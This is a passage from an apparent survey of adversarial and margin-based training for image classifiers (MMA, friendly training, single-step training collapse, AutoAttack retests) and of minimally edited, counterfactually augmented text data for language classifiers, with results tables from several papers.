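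The weight given to each image affects how many images lose margin. Xu and colleagues point out that Ding and colleagues' method treats the divisor in the margin formula as a constant. This changes only the step length when there is one image, but with many images it changes how much each one counts. Xu and colleagues kept the divisor and gave extra weight to images with small margins. These changes cut the share that lost margin from 29.2% to 15.3% among the images that were most vulnerable in the ordinarily trained network.

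In a dataset, "smallest witness" can also mean either the nearest failure for each input or the nearest failure in the whole set, whose distance is the *minimum margin*. Increasing the minimum margin can reduce the average margin. Suppose one input at 0 should get "no" and three at 10 should get "yes", with a threshold between them. At a threshold of 1, the margins are 1, 9, 9 and 9, so the minimum is 1 and the average is 7. Moving the threshold to 5 raises the minimum to 5 but lowers the average to 5.

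Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, observed this trade-off in real data. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. This kind of training had already been proved to approach the rule with the largest minimum margin on data that a linear rule can separate. The minimum margin kept rising as expected, but the average margin fell sharply at first and continued to fall even after the classifier made no training errors. They saw the same pattern in neural networks on CIFAR-10, where they had to estimate the margins.

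No theorem proves that the average margin must fall, and Wu and Yu note that the two margins need not conflict, for instance in a highly symmetric dataset. They regard the average as the better guide to robustness. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits with an added reward for a larger average margin, that margin rose from 0.80 to 1.41, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.2% to 96.0%. Ding and colleagues also try to raise the average, but their method stops rewarding a larger margin for an input once that margin reaches a set limit. It therefore trains on a separate witness for each input still below the limit, rather than on the single smallest witness.

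Fitting many witnesses does not guarantee a large margin. Charles and colleagues study a linear learner that, in each round, may choose any rule consistent with the original data and every perturbed example so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In high dimensions there are very many poor rules, each tilted in a different direction, and an example that rules out one can leave the others consistent with the data, much as a wrong guess at Angluin's password leaves the other passwords possible.

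The same kind of witness works far better with a different learner. This learner takes small gradient steps on the perturbed examples, using the loss of logistic regression (a standard linear method). The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially as the target margin approaches the best achievable one. Without perturbed examples, the same learner can need exponentially many rounds. All the perturbations have one fixed size, smaller than the best achievable margin, so the result doesn't show that the smallest witnesses work best. It does show that how well a learner does depends on how it uses its witnesses as well as on which ones it gets.

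### Edits that change the correct answer

An adversarial change to an image leaves the correct answer the same, so the classifier should ignore it, whereas a *minimal edit* to a text is the smallest change that alters the correct answer, so the classifier should respond to it. Minimal edits resemble the near misses in Winston's arch lessons. People usually write these edits without looking at what a particular model gets wrong, so an edited text is a failure witness only if the model misjudges it.

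Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a lady's two children are eating a pizza. This implies that the two children near her are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second statement makes it contradict the first, but so does changing "two" to "three". A learner trained only on the verb edit may learn that only verbs matter.

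They make this precise in a linear model. The correct label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Some features are relevant: their relation to the label never changes. Others are spurious: they correlate with the label in the training data but may not do so later. Each group of features varies randomly around a mean that flips sign with the label. The learner has unlimited data and fits a linear rule by least squares, which minimises the average squared error.

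Without edited data, the learner can't tell relevant features from spurious ones and gives weight to both. In the edited dataset, each original example is paired with an edited copy that has the opposite label. The edit shifts all the relevant features to the other label's mean and leaves the spurious features alone. Each spurious value then occurs once with each label, so it carries no information about the label, and least squares gives the spurious features zero weight. The learner ends up with exactly the robust rule, which uses all the relevant features and nothing else, without being told which features are spurious.

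The same cancellation makes the learner give zero weight to relevant features that the editor leaves unchanged. An unedited number word, for instance, occurs once with each label, just as the spurious features do. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, obtain the same result with another standard linear method and call it "myopia".

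### When partial edits do more harm than good

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares a learner trained on partial edits with one that has no edited data at all. It adds several assumptions:

- The features are normally distributed with variance one, and are independent of each other once the label is known.
- The relevant features' mean is a vector of length one, and so is the spurious features' mean.
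- At test time the spurious features are pure noise.
- A rule's error is the average squared difference between its output and the robust rule's output.

Let *m* be the squared length of the part of the relevant mean that belongs to the edited features. The whole relevant mean has length one, so *m* is the share of the relevant signal that the edits cover. If ten features are equally informative and the edits change three of them, *m* is 0.3. Joshi and He conclude that partial edits are worse than no edits whenever *m* is below about 0.767.

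That threshold is wrong, and the correct value under their own assumptions is 0.5. The learner without edits has an error of 1/6, as they say. But their calculation for partial edits treats edited and unedited features as uncorrelated. The features are independent once the label is known, but they still move together because both follow the label. With that correlation restored, the error is (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)), which exceeds 1/6 only when *m* is below 0.5. The share of correct answers at test time crosses over at the same point:

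| Training data | Error as printed | Corrected error | Correct answers at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Edits cover 0.25 of the signal | 0.450 | 0.300 | 69.1% |
| Edits cover 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Edits cover 0.75 | 0.179 | 0.071 | 80.7% |
| Edits cover all of it | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

Fan and colleagues' analysis supports the correction. They compare rules by the angle between each rule's weights and the robust rule's weights, and under Joshi and He's assumptions their formula also gives a threshold of 0.5. The formula implies that partial edits help if the ratio of unedited to edited signal is smaller than the ratio of spurious signal to the whole relevant signal. Edits can therefore miss more of the relevant signal and still help when the spurious features are stronger.

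The threshold also depends on how the spurious features change at test time. Proposition 1 assumes that they turn into noise, which is a fairly mild change. If they reversed and pointed to the wrong label, the error without edits would rise from 1/6 to 7/18. A learner trained with partial edits ignores those features, so its error would not change, and it would do worse than the learner without edits only if the edits covered less than an eighth of the relevant signal. The qualitative finding still holds after the correction, but no single threshold applies to real text.

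The model also assumes that every edit changes a relevant feature. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) considers a beer review labeled for smell in which the edit mistakenly changes the sentence about taste. Reversing the opinion about taste is the more harmful error, because taste then changes together with the label. Replacing that sentence with a complaint about the smell makes the review nonsensical but mostly adds noise.

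### Distance and variety

Ding and colleagues' theorem is about the distance to a witness, while Joshi and He's is about which features the witnesses change. A large margin around (3, 4) doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the right features. An editor can also make each edit as small as possible and still leave half the relevant features unchanged.

Asking for the smallest edit that alters the label may even encourage editors to change only one thing. In the linear model, editing all the relevant features moves an example 2 units, while editing half the signal moves it only about 1.4.

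In the linear model, the edits can also be made more varied without changing their size or number. The relevant features are split into two equally informative groups. If every edit changes the first group, the learner gets 76.0% of test cases right, no better than without edits. If half the edits change the first group and half change the second, the same equations give 83.4%, close to the robust rule's 84.1%. Each edit still moves its example about 1.4 units, so the whole gain comes from varying which features change.

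Neither theorem guarantees that a deep network will handle new inputs correctly. Ding and colleagues' result covers some deep networks, but it concerns the margin around a training input. A classifier could store its training images, label everything within some radius of each one correctly, and label everything else "cat". Every training image can then have a large margin while the classifier fails on almost every new photograph that doesn't show a cat. Such a classifier is still a narrow patch with a wider radius, like the table in the opening example with entries added for 37 to 50. A large margin helps with new inputs only if they fall close to training images of the same kind, or if the network extends its rule sensibly between training images, and the theorem assumes neither.

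Joshi and He's proof about changed inputs assumes a linear rule, unlimited data, and features already separated into relevant and spurious. A deep network builds its own features, and a language model has usually learned many useful ones from other text before it sees any edits. The zero weights also depend on pairing every original with an edit. If only some originals have edited copies, the unedited relevant features and the spurious features both keep part of their connection with the label. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far a real language model neglects the features that the edits leave unchanged.

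## Experiments on image classifiers with small and large perturbations

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers ran many experiments that compared small and large failures as training data for image classifiers. Most used the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value. These values run from 0 to 255, and a perturbation of size 8 changes no pixel value by more than 8.

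*Clean accuracy* is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy* at size 8 is the percentage it still gets right after an attack has searched for perturbations up to that size that cause a mistake. No attack can try every perturbation, so the measured robust accuracy depends on how good the attack is, and several figures reported in these years were too high.

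### Searching for large and small failures

The usual search for a worst-case failure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, it climbs the loss:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point close to it.
2. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that is now further from the original than the chosen size allows.
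5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, often between 7 and 20.

Ding and colleagues use PGD to find a near-smallest failure. They run it once, draw a straight line from the image through the point it returns, and search that line for where the classifier's answer changes. If the PGD point fools the classifier, they search between it and the image. If not, they search further out, up to a maximum distance. In both cases they keep halving the interval until they locate the change.

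In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, or a set number of steps (τ) later.

The linear classifier from the previous section, which answers "yes" if 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 is positive, shows how the results differ. Suppose PGD starts at (3, 4), can change each number by up to 4, and takes steps of 1:

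| Step | Point | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 20 | right |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 13 | right |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 6 | right |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | wrong |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −8 | wrong |

Distance here means the largest change to either number. PGD returns (−1, 0), at a distance of 4. Stopping at the first mistake gives (0, 1), at a distance of 3. Ding and colleagues' search finds the point where the score is exactly zero, about (0.14, 1.14), at a distance of 2.86, which is the smallest failure in this example. In a neural network, the nearest failure may not be on the line that PGD picks.

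### Fixed sizes and sizes that follow the margin

Ding and colleagues' method, MMA training, records the distance at which it last found a failure for each image and starts the next search there. It trains only on the unaltered image if the margin has reached a set cap or the classifier already gets the image wrong.

For the remaining images, the unaltered version still counts for a third of the loss. When Ding and colleagues left it out, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD got worse at finding failures.

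They compared MMA training with fixed-size PGD training and attacked each test image 320 times, partly with perturbations designed for other classifiers. The number after PGD is the fixed size, and the number after MMA is the cap:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at size 8 | Robust at size 16 | Robust at size 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD-16 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
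| PGD-24 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD-24, size grown gradually | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA-12 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA-20 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

With fixed-size training, the results depend heavily on the size chosen. Raising it from 8 to 16 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and doesn't improve accuracy against perturbations of size 8, though it nearly doubles accuracy at size 16. Raising MMA's cap from 12 to 32 lowers clean accuracy by only about 4 points. A cap of 32 is far beyond what any of these classifiers can withstand, but it does little harm because MMA matches its training perturbations to the classifier's actual margins.

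The gain in robustness is less impressive. MMA-32 beats PGD-8 by only 0.7 points against perturbations of size 8, but by 6.6 points at size 16, and the two have nearly the same clean accuracy.

PGD-24 failed to learn, which is why it has one of the best scores at size 24. With ten classes, a classifier that names the same class for every image gets 10% right, and no perturbation can change its answers.

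Ding and colleagues fixed the classifier by steadily increasing the perturbation size from 0 to 24 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). This result agrees with the prediction they drew from their theorem and is good evidence for starting with small failures, but the classifier still spent the rest of its training on large ones.

They also measured the margins of 500 training images, this time by straight-line distance. After training at a fixed perturbation size of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with only 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3.0. Fixed-size training pushed some margins beyond 2.5 but left many others close to zero.

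This supports the idea that a single size suits some images but not others, though two details weaken the comparison. Ding and colleagues define the margin of a misclassified image as zero, so part of the difference may be ordinary training error. The fixed size of 2.5 is also five times the size that robustness tests commonly use for this kind of distance, and a smaller one might have worked for more images.

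### Stopping near the first mistake

Zhang and colleagues avoided the worst case for a different reason. A full-size perturbation can move an image of one class deep into the region where the classifier puts images of another. Training then has to fit images of both classes in the same region, which can ruin the classifier. Their "friendly" training uses perturbed images that are only just past the boundary, which mix the classes less.

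They compared friendly training with standard PGD training and with CAT and DAT, which make the perturbations harder as training goes on. They also applied early stopping to TRADES, which trains on the unaltered image and penalises the classifier if its answer changes on the perturbed one. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
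| Standard PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CAT | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| DAT | 85.0% | 48.7% |
| Friendly, up to size 8 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly, up to size 16 | 87.0% | 49.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Friendly TRADES, up to size 8 | 86.6% | 56.0% |
| Friendly TRADES, up to size 16 | 84.4% | 57.1% |

With a perturbation limit of 8, friendly training adds 2 points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. With a limit of 16, it adds 4 points of robust accuracy at about the same clean accuracy. The gains over TRADES are smaller. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, so small differences may come from details of the training runs.

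As τ rises, the training failures move further past the boundary and clean accuracy falls steadily. Robust accuracy rises at first, then levels off once τ reaches about 2. Training on failures a step or two past the first mistake therefore gives better robustness than training on the first mistake itself, but going further lowers clean accuracy with no clear benefit.

The training examples also become harder without a schedule. As the classifier improves, PGD needs more steps to find a mistake, so the first mistake it finds is farther from the original image.

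Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness needn't reduce clean accuracy. That is fair if the comparison is with earlier adversarial training, but friendly training still lowers clean accuracy relative to ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports 96.0% clean accuracy for a similar network with ordinary training, nearly 7 points above the best friendly result.

### What survived a stronger attack

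A PGD attack can miss failures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two causes. One is the fixed step size, which may not suit every classifier. The other is the usual loss, which hardly changes when a classifier is extremely confident. The computer may then round the loss's slope to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

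They combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a similar attack that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is;
- a search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
- a random search that uses no slopes at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein retested 49 classifiers whose answers involve no randomness, and all but one scored lower than their developers had reported. Their results at size 8 on CIFAR-10 include these three (the test of TRADES used a very slightly smaller size):

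| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust, as first reported | Robust under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |

In Croce and Hein's retest, MMA-32 lost its small lead at size 8. Its score fell by 5.7 points, leaving it 2.6 points behind the standard classifier. They did not retest Ding and colleagues' PGD-8, so the comparison isn't perfectly like-for-like, but no evidence remains that MMA-32 has an advantage at that size.

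TRADES scored 52.9% in Ding and colleagues' tests and almost the same under AutoAttack, so its lead over MMA-32 grew from 5.7 to 11.6 points.

The attack aimed at specific wrong classes exposed most of MMA-32's hidden failures. On its own, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 41.7%, whereas the improved PGD with the usual loss left it at 50.1%. MMA training finds its failures with PGD and a similar loss, so the classifier may have become better at resisting that kind of search than at resisting perturbations in general.

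Other parts of the MMA result held up. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, MMA beat standard training by 3.0 points in the original reports and by 2.9 under AutoAttack. For straight-line distance on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 66.1%, although the four other classifiers in that test did better. AutoAttack's main comparison on CIFAR-10 didn't include size 16, where MMA-32 had its larger lead over PGD-8.

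Early stopping seems to rely less on weaknesses in PGD. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) tested TRADES with early stopping on a small network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. Its robust accuracy was 52.8% under PGD and 49.8% under AutoAttack, a drop of 2.9 points. The accuracy of ordinary TRADES dropped by 2.5 points on a larger network.

The same researchers tested two methods that keep full-size perturbations but concentrate on vulnerable images. GAIR-AT gives more weight to images on which PGD can fool the model in fewer steps. Its robust accuracy was 67.3% under PGD, almost 10 points above standard training on the same network, but 46.4% under AutoAttack, more than 7 points below standard training. The researchers' own method, ARoW, gives more weight to images for which the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer after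 perturbation. It scored 55.2% under AutoAttack, slightly better than both TRADES and standard training. Concentrating on the images nearest to failure can therefore help, but a PGD score alone is not enough to tell whether it has helped.

### Resisting large perturbations and failing on small ones

PGD training is slow because every step requires another calculation through the whole network. A faster method takes a single step of the full permitted size. At size 8, it raises or lowers every pixel value by 8, whichever increases the loss.

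In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) describe how a classifier trained on single-step attacks can lose its robustness within one epoch, even if each step starts from a random point near the image. This is called *catastrophic overfitting*. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained a classifier that ended up more accurate against single full-size steps (95.1%) than on clean images (84.5%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

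Much smaller perturbations also fooled such classifiers. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) tested one classifier before and after it collapsed in epoch 13. Before the collapse, longer steps reduced accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step length, a change of roughly 1.6 to each pixel value, and rose again as the step got longer.

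The single-step method relies on the loss rising all the way along its line, so that the far end is the worst point. A network can satisfy this training by bending its decision boundary so that it classifies the far end correctly but misclassifies a stretch before it. The training examples come from the far end, so they no longer make the classifier fail and do nothing to correct those errors.

Kim and colleagues measured this by testing 100 points along the line for each image and counting how often the classifier was right at both ends but wrong somewhere between them. In one run, such images appeared at epoch 22, just as robustness collapsed. They disappeared at epoch 45, and robustness returned. They came back around epoch 72, and robustness never recovered.

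Training on failures as large as the limit allowed taught the classifier to handle only one distance along one line, which is a clear case of a narrow patch. Choosing larger failures therefore does not protect against narrow patches.

### Training on the smallest step that fools the model

Kim and colleagues keep the cheap single direction but choose a length for each image. With three checkpoints, the method works like this:

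1. Calculate the direction of the full-size step as usual.
2. Run the classifier on the original image and on the points one third, two thirds and all of the way along.
3. Train on the first of these that the classifier gets wrong.
4. If it gets them all right, train on the full-size perturbation.

The extra checks only require running the classifier forwards, which is cheaper than calculating new directions. Averaged over three runs at size 8, the results were:

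| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust to one full-size step | Robust under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-size step | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| Smallest fooling step, three checkpoints | 87.7% | 50.5% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| PGD with 2 steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| PGD with 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The change prevented the collapse with little extra computation and gave the best clean accuracy of the four. The smallest fooling step is therefore a good fix for a weak search. But seven-step PGD, a better search that looks for the worst failure instead of the smallest, produced a classifier that was 7 points more robust.

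In a control experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded the average perturbation size that their method chose in each epoch, then trained another classifier using that size for every image. This classifier still collapsed. A small average size was not enough to prevent collapse, so it must have mattered that the method tested each image and chose a size to suit it.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also points to differences between images. Training on the images with the steepest loss led to a collapse, while training on those with a shallow loss did not. Adjusting the step size for each image allowed larger steps without a collapse.

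Adjusting the length is not always enough, though. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with a method that estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary and steps just beyond it, without checking whether the resulting image fools the classifier. At size 8 this training also collapsed, but more slowly, as its perturbations became shorter and stopped causing errors. Kim and colleagues' method tests the classifier's actual answers, so it can detect a failure that an estimate misses.

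Small perturbations aren't necessary either. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse by adding stronger random noise before the single step and letting the result go beyond the usual limit. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that removing the limit raised robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 43.6% to 47.6% and let them train at perturbation sizes up to 11, where the earlier method had failed above 8. The noise also makes the training examples more varied, which may account for some of the benefit.

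Another approach keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, so that a single step leads to a real worst case. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that this gives better robustness than Kim and colleagues' method when both train with larger perturbations.

Even a stable method may do much better on its training images than on new ones. Kim and colleagues' classifier withstood seven-step PGD on nearly 100% of its training images. On test images, it classified only 50.5% correctly under a single full-size step, which is a weaker attack. About half of the robustness it had learned did not carry over to new photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Two-step PGD training showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to small witnesses.

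### How margin-based training compares today

RobustBench is a public, AutoAttack-based ranking of robust classifiers. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at size 8. The 98 classifiers, all from 2024 or earlier, had an average robust accuracy of 53.4%, 12 points above MMA-32. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different classifier first, but it uses the same type of very large network, WideResNet-94-16.

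Networks and training sets have also grown, so the gap between 41.4% and 75.3% doesn't measure the effect of perturbation size. In the figures Yang, Kong and Kim collected, TRADES alone reached 54.3% under AutoAttack. A version with 500,000 extra images reached 59.6%, even though its network had fewer layers. A fair test would change the perturbations and keep the network and data the same.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) come closer to this in *Does simple trump complex?*, which compares several margin-based methods on CIFAR-10 using one fairly small network. The simplest methods estimate the margin from the score and its slope at the original image, as in the calculation 20/5 = 4 for the linear classifier, and reward the network for increasing the estimate. They do this without constructing a failing image. The most elaborate method, Xu and colleagues' DyART, searches for the nearest failure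 and is designed to stop images from losing margin.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust under improved PGD | Robust under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated margin | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Estimated margin, extra weight on small margins | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Estimated margin replaced by a search for the nearest failure | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The method that looked best under PGD had almost no real robustness, while DyART kept nearly all of its score. DyART also lost a lot of clean accuracy, though Brooks and colleagues had left out the ten million synthetic images and the weight averaging that its developers used. They didn't train the same network on fixed-size perturbations, so we can't tell from their results whether margin-based training has an advantage over the standard method.

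Brooks and colleagues' most relevant result is that searching for the nearest failure did not help by itself. It made the simple method less robust under PGD and left its robustness at zero under AutoAttack. They suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates more accurately how each weight affects the margin, but they didn't test that calculation separately from DyART's other features. If they are right, a better smallest witness is of little use unless the training method also accurately calculates how to change the weights in response.

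## Experiments with minimal edits to text

Joshi and He's linear model predicts that a classifier trained on minimal edits will neglect any relevant feature the editors did not change. Experiments on real language models mostly support this prediction, though the damage depends on how varied the edits are and how much ordinary data accompanies them.

### How people make the edits

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit film reviews. Workers had to reverse each review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each review took about five minutes to edit, and 1,707 edited reviews went into the training set.

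Other workers edited natural language inference examples from SNLI, a large collection of statements about everyday scenes. In this task, a classifier reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if students are in a lecture hall, they are indoors. A worker turned this implication into a contradiction by changing the second statement to put the students on a soccer field. The workers edited each statement separately, once for each of the other two answers, so every original example gained four edited versions.

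An edited text resembles a smallest witness because it lies just across a boundary from a text with a different answer. But this is the true boundary between answers, and the classifier may already have learned it. Kaushik and colleagues' results show how often classifiers had not. BERT, an early pretrained language model, misjudged only 18% of the edited reviews after training on the originals, while a small network without pretraining misjudged 44%. In language inference, BERT misjudged 60% of the examples with an edited first statement.

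Nobody checked that the edits were the smallest possible. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

### The original hope and a harder test

Kaushik and colleagues hoped the edits would separate relevant features from spurious ones. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had treated "romantic" as a sign of a good film and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers left such words alone, so they stopped predicting the label once the training data included the edited reviews.

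The benefit carried over to other kinds of text. BERT trained on 3,400 film reviews, half of them edited, classified 85.1% of Amazon product reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 ordinary film reviews. Its accuracy was also about 4 points higher on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. Across five types of classifier and these three tests, training on the edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

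The results for language inference were less clear. Using edits for some of the 8,300 training examples raised BERT's accuracy on edited first statements from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 77.8% to 73.5%. The edited test examples came from the same editing process as the edited training examples, so a classifier could have scored higher on them just by learning what these workers tended to change.

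Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models on MNLI, a harder test of the same task with text from ten sources. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets: the 1,700 original examples alone, the 8,300 examples with the edits added, and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Adding the edits to the originals helped, but the median result was no better than with the same number of ordinary examples.

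Huang and colleagues suggest that variety explains this. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, twice as many as the originals alone but fewer than the 60,200 in the ordinary set. An edited example repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh example. They see no obvious reason to pay for edited examples as training data if writing one takes as long as writing a fresh example.

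Joshi and He made a similar comparison with two models. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% with ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suspect that a better pretrained model can already learn from ordinary examples much of what the edits are meant to teach.

### Training on one kind of edit

To test whether classifiers learn only the features that editors change, Joshi and He sorted the language-inference edits into six types:

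- adding or removing a negation;
- changing a number or quantity;
- swapping single words for others of the same grammatical type;
- inserting words;
- deleting words;
- replacing whole phrases.

Three types had enough examples for training. For each of these, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edited versions, then tested it on all six types. A fourth training set held 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The accuracies are averages over five random seeds:

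| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

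Training on insertions raised the score on insertions by 4 points but lowered it by 7 on word swaps and 14 on negations. This is close to a narrow patch, since the classifier improved on the kind of change it saw and got worse at others that ordinary training would have covered. The only other gain was on deletions, possibly because a pair made by deleting a word looks the same as a pair made by inserting it, with the two texts in the opposite order.

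Phrase replacement, a broad category that includes many changes resembling the other types, was the exception and avoided the damage. It did better than ordinary data on three of the six tests, but the averages over all six were nearly the same, at 72.8% for phrase replacement and 72.7% for ordinary data.

The damage was also milder when edits made up a small part of the training set. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When the replacements were word swaps, accuracy rose on all five types of edit they tested, including by nearly 10 points on quantities. When the replacements were negations, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on word swaps and phrase replacements but rose on the other three types. The thousands of ordinary questions probably kept the classifier from relying too heavily on one kind of change.

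Joshi and He then varied the number of edit types while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions alone, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they added other types one at a time. This is the most direct experimental support for variety, because the amount of data stayed the same. But insertions had generalised worst of all the types, so part of the gain may come from replacing them with better edits rather than from having more types.

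The full mixture of types beat ordinary data at this size, but ordinary data overtook it as the training sets grew past about 2,000 examples. New ordinary examples kept adding relevant features, while new edits probably repeated many of the same changes.

### New shortcuts

Editors can also introduce spurious patterns. Inserting "not" is often the quickest way to turn an implied statement into a contradiction, so an editor trying to make small changes has a reason to use it. Contradictions were already the most common class among SNLI examples with a negation word in the second statement, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased their share.

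Classifiers learned this pattern. One test adds "and false is not true" to the second statement in each pair, which adds a negation without changing the correct answer. Accuracy on this test was 57.5% after ordinary training and 49.6% after training with edits. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on naturally written examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions. Huang and colleagues also found that training with edits gave worse results on the first test, even compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone.

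The edits strengthened a second pattern, in which many shared words between the two statements signal that the first implies the second. The evidence for this comes from the training data, not measured accuracy. On HANS, a test built to catch this shortcut, classifiers scored below 10% on the relevant examples with or without edits, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Larger and more natural edits

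*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger edits would work better. It used two language models, one adapted to positive reviews and one to negative, and rewrote each sentence with the model of the opposite sentiment. The rewrite had to keep the original's main concepts, such as "film" and "source material", but could change the rest. In one version the rewrite also kept the original's longest neutral opening, and in the other only its first word.

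They compared these rewrites with minimal edits by crowd workers and by two earlier programs. Each RoBERTa classifier trained on 8,173 sentences, of which 2,203 were edits except in the first row. The last column is a test of film reviews that experts had minimally edited:

| Edits in the training data | Edit distance | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 86.9% |
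| Automatic, removing or replacing words | 8 | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Automatic, using antonyms | 13 | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| Rewrite keeping the neutral opening | 48 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewrite keeping the first word | 89 | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Minimal edits by people | 20 | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The rewrites beat the automatic minimal edits on all three kinds of unfamiliar text, by up to 2 points. But they didn't beat human minimal edits overall. The human edits were better on Twitter and on expert edits, about equal on Amazon and slightly worse on Yelp. The automatic edits may therefore have done worse because of their quality. They were less fluent, and in a check of 50 examples they reversed the sentiment less often than the rewrites, although only about half of the rewrites that kept the neutral opening reversed it.

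Howard and colleagues also generated several rewrites of each sentence and compared training on the closest with training on the most distant. Training on the closest gave slightly better results on Twitter, Amazon and expert edits, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and about equal results on Yelp. Dropping the required concepts lowered results on every test except ordinary film reviews. Staying close to the original therefore helps, but an edit can be good without being the smallest possible.

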